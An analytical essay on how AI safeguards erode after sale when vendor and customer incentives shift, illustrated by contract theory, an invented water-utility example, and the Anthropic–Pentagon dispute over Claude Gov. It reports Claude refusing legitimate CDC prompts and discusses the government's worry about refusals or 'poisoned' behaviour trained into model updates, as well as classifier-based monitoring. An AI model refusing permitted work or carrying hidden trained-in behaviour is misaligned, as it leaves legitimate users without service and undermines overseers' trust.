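# Designing AI systems that stay safe when vendor and customer incentives diverge after deployment

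## Why agreement at the time of sale does not last

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) buy it from a vendor, which supplies a model or a finished system and may maintain it for years. The customer is the organisation that buys and uses the system. Third parties are people who are affected by the system but have no contract about it, such as a job applicant whose CV it ranks. In European Union law, the vendor is roughly the "provider" and the customer is roughly the "deployer".

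A safeguard is any feature, limit or procedure meant to prevent harm from the system, such as a filter on a model's output or a rule that a person must approve its decisions. Vendor and customer usually agree on some safeguards at the time of sale, and both may be sincere. Afterwards, changes in budgets, workloads and markets alter what each party gains or loses by keeping a safeguard. Incentive drift is a change of this kind that occurs while the party's values stay the same. Once nobody can count on either party to keep cooperating, the options are to trust the vendor, trust the customer, bind both by law, or design the system so that its safeguards don't depend on either party's goodwill.

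### Who still decides what

Suppose a water company buys an AI system to set the chemical dosing at its treatment works. An engineer reviews each change before it takes effect, and the vendor runs a monitoring service that looks for odd recommendations. Both parties still have much to decide after they sign the contract.

| Decision | Customer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring | Sets dosing limits and alarms; chooses which changes need an engineer | Sets the defaults and the range of options |
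| Monitoring | Reviews changes; sees what happens at the works | Watches usage, where it has access; sees patterns across customers |
| Updating | Accepts, delays or refuses new versions | Repairs faults; ends support for old versions |
| Paying | Funds the engineer's time; renews or cuts the subscription | Funds the monitoring service and the staff behind it |
| Withdrawing | Switches the system off or moves to a rival | Suspends access or closes the product |

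Where the model runs determines how much of the vendor's column in the table stays with the vendor. In a hosted deployment, the model runs on computers that the vendor can monitor, change or switch off. In a static deployment, the customer has a fixed copy that the vendor can't see or change, so nearly everything in the table passes to the customer.

Knowledge about an AI system, like control over it, is spread across several parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) follows the supply chain from the developer of a model to the "recipient", who experiences the model's actions but had no part in producing them. Developers know their models' limitations but not how buyers will use them, while the firms that use the models know the work but may not know how the models can fail. Commercial secrecy explains part of this, but some risks arise only when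 components from several suppliers interact, so nobody could have warned about them.

After the sale, safety can fail in three ways. The customer may stop using the system as intended. For example, an engineer may start approving changes in batches, or a manager may widen dosing limits to silence an alarm. The vendor may stop supporting the system by ending the monitoring service or leaving a known fault in an old version. Or both may be content with an arrangement that harms someone else.

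The hardest of these problems to notice arises when vendor and customer are both satisfied. When the parties quarrel, as the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon did over permitted uses of the Claude models, outsiders can at least see that something is at stake. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) describes a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. The tool had learned the bias from past hiring decisions and was deployed without meaningful oversight, none of which required anyone to break an agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies generally have less incentive to invest in preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

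### What a contract leaves open

A longer contract that includes both the engineer's review and the monitoring service helps, but economists have spent decades explaining why it can't solve the whole problem.

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), reviews the theory he developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. Real contracts leave out important things, so it matters who has the right to decide about them. Hart calls this the residual control right, and on his account, owning an asset means holding this right. In his example, a power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal costs the plant more to burn and the mine less to produce, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. Because the plant has no other mine nearby, the mine can demand a high price for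 switching to cleaner coal, which economists call hold-up.

A water company's AI system might start making a kind of faulty recommendation that nobody had seen at the time of sale. The contract requires review and monitoring, but the parties never settled whether a thirty-second glance counts as review or whether the monitoring must cover the new fault. In practice, the customer decides whether the glance is enough, and the vendor decides whether to monitor for the fault.

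A second case in the lecture is closer to an AI safeguard. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied private prisons, whose contracts with the government detail food, hygiene and health care but leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of staff. An operator can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaching the contract. Hart cites some evidence that violence is higher in private prisons. The operator keeps the saving, and much of the harm falls on prisoners and guards who had no say in the contract.

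The theory has a known weakness. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that fully rational parties could make up for the missing terms by writing in a procedure of announcements, challenges and heavy fines that makes honesty the best course. Hart accepts the logic but knows of no contract that uses such a procedure, and concludes that real parties are not fully rational.

So Hart and Moore built a different model, in which a party that feels badly treated gives less than its best while staying within the contract, which they call shading. A seller might deliver a slightly deficient product, and a buyer might hold back information that would make the seller's task easier. Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested the idea on students who played buyers and sellers. Sellers shaded significantly when the contract let the buyer pick the price afterwards. They rarely did so when the contract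 fixed the price in advance, even though the fixed price left them almost no profit. A laboratory game about prices is quite different from safety engineering, but a customer that resents a mid-contract change of terms and stops reporting faults would fit the pattern, and the vendor's monitoring depends on those reports.

Competition among vendors protects a customer fairly well before it signs, but less well afterwards, when leaving is harder. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) explains why. Buyer and seller invest in things that lose value outside their relationship, including what their staff learn on the job, so a competition among many bidders becomes an exchange between a few parties who depend on each other. Williamson thinks most people do what they say most of the time, but that they may defect from the spirit of a deal when a large disturbance raises the stakes and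 defection becomes advantageous. He reports that there were over 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006 and that they broadly supported it. These tests concern how firms organise their transactions, so they are only indirect evidence about safeguards.

It is less clear how far AI customers become dependent in this way. In a 2026 survey of enterprise leaders, reported by eCommerceNews, 47% said that losing their main AI vendor would break at least one key business function. Zapier, the company behind the survey, sells software for switching between AI models, so it has an interest in the result. Hart's power plant could also protect itself by building at an equal distance from several mines, and many AI customers seem to do something similar. a16z, a venture capital firm, found that 81% of the enterprises it surveyed use three or more model families in testing or production, though it also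 found that switching costs are rising. A firm with a second model may still not be able to move a whole workflow to it with the alarms and review steps intact. A customer can instead run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The consultancy BCG points out that this reduces dependence on a provider but can create dependence on a particular version of the model and the systems around it.

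Moral hazard would remain even if switching were free. A party takes less care when others bear part of the loss from its carelessness and cannot see how careful it is. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out one consequence in 1991, which UNSW's explainer *What is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) illustrates with schools. If teachers' pay depends heavily on test scores, they shift effort away from creativity, which is hard to measure. A contract that rewards the water company's vendor for uptime and quick responses encourages the same shift away from patient fault-finding.

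*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accident law to the supply chain. When several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that would bear none of the loss will tend to underinvest in preventing it. Vendor and customer can divide losses between themselves by contract, but that doesn't help the person who is harmed.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, formally models part of this with one vendor and several competing customers. The vendor chooses its safety spending, then bargains with each customer over the access fee. The customers then add their own safety spending and compete. Accidents cost the customers money but cost the vendor nothing directly. In this model, competition generally drives customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the vendor may spend too little because the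 fee does not return the full value of its spending. The finding about customers depends on accidents costing them money, and Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice. It does not directly apply to a rare disaster whose victims are mostly outsiders.

### Drift that nobody decides on

So far each party has made a deliberate choice. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how an organisation can reach the same outcome without anyone choosing it. Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who had spent decades studying hazardous industrial plants, pictures daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. People try small variations in how they work, which he compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Together these variations drift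 towards the limit of safe performance, because management pushes work away from economic failure and staff move away from unacceptable workload. Safety campaigns push work back from that limit, but only while someone keeps them going.

Backup protections can make the drift harder to see, because when several defences guard against the same accident, a breach of one has no visible effect. Rasmussen concludes that under cost pressure such defences are likely to degenerate over time. How far one person can safely relax a defence then depends on how much people in other departments have already weakened the others. His main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, the design of the berths and time pressure from management all contributed, and they came from people in different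 parts of the business at different times. He interprets the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl similarly.

This evidence calls for some caution. Rasmussen worked backwards from accidents, so we cannot learn from his cases how many organisations felt the same pressures and stayed safe. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift, but his forces were already built into the model, so it mainly confirms that the account is coherent. The cases also involve ferries and chemical plants rather than software. The mechanism needs only cost pressure, workload and overlapping defences, though, and the water company has all of these. Its defences are also spread over two organisations, a complication Rasmussen found in shipping. The engineer skims because the vendor is monitoring, while the vendor trims the monitoring because an engineer checks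 everything, and neither can see that the other has cut back.

AI may increase the workload pressure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people can afford to check an AI system's work only while checking costs less than the most anyone would pay for it. The cost rises with the wage of the expert doing the checking and with the time an error takes to appear, and it falls with the expert's experience. More computing power makes the system's output cheaper but leaves the expert's hours as scarce as before. In the model, firms have an incentive to let the system work unsupervised on tasks that nobody can afford to check.

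### An example with numbers

The figures below are invented. Suppose an accident at the water company would cost $10 million in total, and losing the engineer's review would raise the annual chance of one by 1 percentage point. Losing the review would then add $100,000 a year to expected losses. The customer would bear 30% of that, the vendor 10%, and third parties 60%.

At first, skipping the review would save the customer $20,000 a year, less than its $30,000 share of the expected loss, so it keeps the review. Then the system takes over more of the works, the number of changes grows, and the saving rises to $60,000, so the customer drops the review.

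The vendor's monitoring service is a separate safeguard with the same effect on risk, and it costs $40,000 a year to run. At first it protects $100,000 of profit margin, because customers would leave or pay less without it. It also saves the vendor its $10,000 share of the expected loss, so the service is worth $110,000 to the vendor. Then rivals stop offering monitoring, buyers stop asking for it, and the margin it protects falls to $25,000. The service is now worth $35,000 to the vendor, which is less than it costs, so the vendor ends it.

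| Per year | Customer's review | Vendor's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from dropping it, at first | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Deciding party's loss from dropping it, at first | $30,000 | $110,000 |
| Saving from dropping it, later | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Deciding party's loss from dropping it, later | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| Deciding party's net gain from dropping it | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Society's net loss | $40,000 | $60,000 |

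Society's loss is the full $100,000 of expected harm minus the cost saved. This excludes the vendor's margin, which is assumed to be a transfer between firms. Both parties care about clean water no less than before, yet both decisions are bad for society. The vendor makes the worse one for a gain of only $5,000.

Better bargaining between the two firms would not preserve the review. Williamson recalls Ronald Coase's result that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties to a harm would always reach an efficient outcome. That result requires everyone affected to take part in the bargaining, and here third parties do not. Skipping review saves $60,000, while the vendor and the customer together bear $40,000 of the expected loss. The customer could pay the vendor $15,000 a year to agree to the change, leaving both firms better off and third parties $60,000 a year worse off.

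### Three remedies

In both cases the deciding party keeps the safeguard as long as

saving from dropping it < (its share of the loss × expected loss) + margin protected.

The customer's margin term is zero in the example. The inequality suggests three remedies.

Someone can make safe use cheaper, which shrinks the left-hand side. A tool that cut the cost of review from $60,000 to below $30,000 would keep the engineer at work, and the vendor would keep its monitoring if the cost fell from $40,000 to below $35,000. But Rasmussen cautions that people often adapt to a safety improvement in ways that cancel it. A manager who sees review taking half the time may give the engineer a second treatment plant to cover. He thought it more promising to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them. The water company, for example, might display how many changes went through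 with no real review.

Liability rules, insurance or contract terms can instead make the deciding party bear more of the loss. The customer's share would have to rise from 30% to more than 60%, but the vendor's only from 10% to more than 15%. Both conditions can hold at once if third parties bear less than a quarter of the loss. A larger share may also encourage the wrong kind of effort. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI, warns that firms trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and then hide what they learn from an accident to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

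The remaining remedy is to make the safeguard harder to remove. Dropping the review would have to bring the customer trouble or penalties worth more than $30,000 a year, and ending the monitoring would have to bring the vendor more than $5,000 worth. Alternatively, removal could require the consent of somebody who does not share in the saving. This works even when the first two remedies have failed, because it leaves the party's incentives alone and limits its ability to act on them. But the safeguard's designers must fix it in advance, knowing no more about the future than the people who drafted the contract. If the dosing limits turn out to be wrong in a drought, the water company will need a quick way to change them.

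## How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over Claude

The water company is invented, but a real vendor and customer have argued over safeguards in unusual detail before several judges. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, disagreed about two limits on what the department could do with Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

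The fullest account of the facts is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. Lin ruled without a trial, on facts she found to be undisputed. Many of the technical facts come from sworn statements by two Anthropic executives. These statements are fairly strong evidence because the government had strong reason to contradict them but didn't, though they are weaker evidence than an independent inspection would be.

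### From first use to the deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Relations were good. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

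Anthropic's usage policy is its contractual list of what customers may not do with Claude. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Throughout, it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. As an example of such warfare, the federal appeals court in Washington described a model that identifies a target, determines that the criteria for an attack are met, and launches the strike by itself (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Cir. 2026).

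In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, one of the department's own platforms. The department wanted to replace every restriction with an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the customer use the system for any legal purpose, whatever the vendor's policy says. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every departmental contract for AI services, so exempting Anthropic would now have meant departing from a department-wide rule.

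Part of this looks like incentive drift, since wider deployment probably made each restriction a greater burden on the department. But the department had also changed its policy on what a supplier may ask for, and no forecast of that burden at the time of sale would have captured the change.

From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary of War Emil Michael traded draft terms by email. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth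 was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI announced its own defence agreement within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined, under two statutes, that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

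### What Anthropic could and could not do

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to follow its usage policy.

Claude Gov's monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software couldn't intervene. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

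Claude Gov was also a static deployment. Once a model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and the model could not change on its own. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Before each new model went into use, the department and outside cloud companies tested it on prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests, and the department decided whether to accept the model.

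Michael wrote in the four-page memo that supplied the department's whole rationale that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He repeated the claim in a court declaration on 17 March. His next declaration, a week later, left it out and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government was telling the court that live access to a deployed model was not its "true concern". It feared that Anthropic might deliver a new version with harmful behaviour already trained into it, which its lawyers called poisoning.

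Lin took the change of argument as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. The fear raised later should still be addressed on its merits, because static deployment does not remove it.

### What each side feared

A customer who deploys a model also gets the behavior its developer trained into it. Anthropic has made Claude refuse to help build biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains the model on a "constitution", a document of general principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. It is hard to predict how Claude will apply such principles in untested situations. Huamani (2026) reported that government lawyers at one hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department couldn't evaluate them as it would hardware. A commander who relies on Claude during an operation has to worry that it might refuse a request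 at a critical moment.

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The D.C. Circuit said government users had met this kind of refusal more than once. According to Lin, however, the CDC was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The episode shows that trained-in limits can obstruct a legitimate public body, but it is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic tailors to government users.

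The department's second worry came from an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to another of the department's software suppliers. Lin found nothing to show whether the executive was asking about reliability, legality or something else. Before the department took action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority saw the episode as a dispute about whether the contract permitted the use, one that left the department unsure that Claude would perform when needed.

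Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to the department it gave a private company a veto over military decisions that the law already allowed. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

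Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. It objected to lethal autonomous warfare for engineering reasons. Amodei told Michael that the company's training and testing had shown Claude could not yet do this reliably, and that a mistake could kill people. He said the proposals came from knowledge of how the models fail and were not an attempt to second-guess the military's expertise. Anthropic also said it had never objected to a particular military operation.

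Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was mostly about gaps in the law. Amodei wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to stay within the law gives little protection to the people under surveillance, who are third parties. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

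I find these two arguments unequal.

The reliability argument rests on Anthropic's own testing, and it would no longer hold if a later model proved reliable enough. The department also ran its own tests and could have checked the claim. The surveillance problem, by contrast, gets worse as models improve. The department can fairly reply that Congress, not a software supplier, should decide what the law forbids, but until Congress acts, nobody enforces a limit on surveillance.

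### Why two courts disagreed

The two courts had to decide whether the department could label Anthropic a security risk, not who should set such limits. Everyone accepted that the department could stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
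| What conduct counts | Sabotage or other subversion | Manipulating the product, even openly |
| Why the department acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Fair notice to Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Outcome | For Anthropic | For the department, 2–1 |

Congress wrote § 3252 in response to fears that suppliers might slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. Lin read it as covering hidden acts by a hostile party, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them. She also found that the department had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, and she found no sign that he had. The risk assessment should have come from the department's intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.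 The government conceded that no statute supported the order against contractors doing business with Anthropic.

Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt or manipulate its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority looked at what a supplier does to a product's function, not at why. Training Claude to refuse certain tasks therefore counted as manipulation. RedState quotes a passage in which Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions".

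The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation even though the government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A defence system that relied on Claude might then "fail to engage".

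This can be true alongside Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means, although the two seem to conflict. Anthropic could not control a model already in service, but it could train the next one to refuse. Lin describes the limits as purely contractual, which suggests that Anthropic had not done so for these two uses.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk, she argued that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

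The text partly supports the majority, since "any person" is plainly wider than "an adversary". But commercial AI models generally refuse some requests, so on this reading nearly every developer manipulates its product. The statute still requires an agency head to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. How much this protects a vendor depends on how closely judges examine the finding, and here the majority accepted it.

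The different statutes do not explain the disagreement about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning. He pointed out that Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, and the department gave it a contract anyway. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only once the company had rejected the any-lawful-use clause. Henderson did not reach the free speech question because she had already found that the statute didn't authorise the exclusion.

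Lin drew the opposite conclusion from mostly the same events. The two limits had been in force for two years without causing the department problems, and Michael complained in the memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also thought the government's later conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, because by April the White House was discussing joint work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The two explanations are hard to separate by timing alone, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and a public criticism.

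### Where the case stands

Anthropic's win in California did not lift the exclusion under § 4713. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) advises defence contractors to keep treating it as binding. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against court interference in military purchasing during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. Anthropic challenged that too.

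On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties filed a supporting brief. They warned that no developer could promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

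In November, a Trump-aligned think tank filed in support of the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November, the administration urged the full D.C. Circuit to deny the petition for rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending that day. The appeal in the California case was open as of October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

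### What static deployment left unsolved

Because the deployment was static, Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during an operation, however strongly it disapproved. But the department still depended on Anthropic for what the model had learned in training and for the next version. If the department rejected a new version, it had to keep the old one or find another supplier.

The department's main protection was testing. Realistic prompts should catch a refusal that appears in situations the testers thought of, but are less likely to catch one that appears only in an unusual situation, whether or not Anthropic intended it. The government gave Lin no evidence that its tests were inadequate, so the size of this gap is unknown. Attestation, cryptographic proof of the software running on a machine, could confirm that the department was running the version it had tested, but could not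 show how that version would behave in a new situation.

Anthropic was in a weaker position. The holder of a safeguard is the party whose continued action or consent the safeguard needs to work, and the department held both limits. If the department had broken one, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from the department, a partner or the press. This helps explain the executive's question about the overseas operation, since asking around was one of the few checks the company had left. The department counted the question against Anthropic.

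Anthropic could have relied less on the department keeping its word by training Claude Gov to refuse both uses. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713, that would count as manipulating the product and could justify excluding the company. A vendor to the US government therefore has to either accept a limit it can't enforce or risk losing the customer by training the model to refuse, unless the customer agrees to the refusal and continues to agree.

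Anthropic and the Pentagon also never agreed on a procedure for emergency exceptions. The water company needed a quick way to change its dosing limits in a drought, and a military user has an even greater need for quick exceptions. If the vendor must approve each one by telephone, an operation may have to wait for a company to answer. Letting the customer approve its own exceptions avoids that delay, but the vendor must again trust the customer to keep to the limit.

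Most customers, such as hospitals and banks, can negotiate or leave if they dislike a vendor's limits, but unlike the Pentagon, they can't cite national security to bar their contractors from using the vendor's products in work for them. The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic is therefore a poor guide to ordinary commercial disputes. The technical problems apply much more widely, because any customer with a static deployment is equally free to ignore a usage policy and will find it just as hard to know what the model will do in untested situations.

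## Whether the vendor or the customer should have control

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was an extreme case of a common question about who should have the final say on a safeguard when vendor and customer disagree. Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage policy, and the Pentagon couldn't fully predict when the model would refuse a request. Both wanted more control.

### The case for the vendor

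The vendor trained the model, tested it and collects reports of its failures, so it should know better than any customer where the model goes wrong. Anthropic relied on this argument when it told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A vendor also sees errors across many customers. If the dosing system at one water company recommends too much chlorine after a sensor fault, the staff there may blame bad luck. A vendor that serves 200 waterworks might see the same error at six of them in a month and work out the cause. If it hosts the model, it can correct every customer's system the same afternoon.

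A faulty update would reach all 200 just as quickly, though, and a waterworks that had kept its old version would escape it.

OpenAI argued for vendor control in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a defence of its deal with the Pentagon. The company insisted on "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters and other protections that run alongside the model. It criticised other AI companies for cutting back such protections in national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. Judge Lin later described Anthropic's limits as purely contractual, which gives that criticism some support.

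### How a vendor keeps control

Most of a vendor's power comes from hosting, because every request and answer passes through computers it controls. The usage policy gives the vendor a contractual reason to step in when a customer violates it.

The vendor needs automated monitoring to notice a breach, because no staff could read everything. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise a particular kind of misuse, scores each request or answer. The vendor's software typically allows those with low scores, blocks those with the highest and sends some of the rest to human reviewers, who can check the account's other activity.

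Even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose customers send a million requests a day and ten of them are harmful. A classifier that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless requests, will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real. To sort them, reviewers need to know who is asking and why, and the customer usually knows that better than the vendor.

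Graduated access reduces the number of people the vendor has to worry about. A new customer starts with limited functions and gets riskier ones after showing who it is, what it needs them for and that it has followed the rules so far. The dosing system might make only recommendations for its first six months, then start changing doses by itself. Anthropic's looser policy for the Pentagon was similar, although it depended more on who the customer was than on its record.

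As a last resort, the vendor can suspend the account. Threatening to do this works best against a customer that can do without the system for a week. A vendor that cut off a waterworks without warning could endanger the town it meant to protect, unless the staff could go back to dosing the water by hand. The customer knows this, so it may not take the threat seriously.

### What Microsoft could see

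In 2025, Microsoft used its power to suspend some services to a military customer. On 6 August, the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

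Because Microsoft hosted the services, it could switch off particular subscriptions and leave the rest of its work for the ministry running, which it could not have done with a usage policy alone.

But Microsoft had not found the problem itself. Smith said the company does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation because it has promised them privacy. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. The records supported parts of the newspaper's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the *Guardian* for its reporting and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

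The suspension came seven weeks after the first story. By then, the *Guardian* reported, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands. The suspension ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but probably did much less for the people whose calls the unit had recorded.

The case mostly concerned storage, and a vendor that hosts a model can often see more than a company that only stores data. But a promise of confidentiality would limit the vendor in the same way. Many hospitals, banks and governments won't buy a hosted system without one, so vendors may see least of the customers with the most sensitive uses.

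### What OpenAI's defence agreement rests on

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. The company announced three red lines: its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

OpenAI relies on more than the contract to enforce these limits. The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers itself and refuses to supply a model without safety training. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the department. If the department breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

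The published contract language is weaker than the red lines. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", almost the same phrase that Anthropic refused. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon directive it cites calls for testing and appropriate human judgement, but does not ban such weapons. The limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a person's approval.

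The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left open how much constraint would be enough. On 2 March OpenAI published stronger wording, agreed with the department, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. The ban now also covers personal data that the department buys commercially. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

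Anthropic's complaint about gaps in surveillance law applies to much of this. The March wording narrows one gap by addressing purchased data. But the word "intentionally" does not rule out accidental collection, which Anthropic had also warned about, and the ban does not protect foreigners.

OpenAI says the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing its own policies. The passage OpenAI published clearly ties only the weapons directive to a specific version, dated January 2023. Other parts of the contract may clarify whether the surveillance rules are fixed too.

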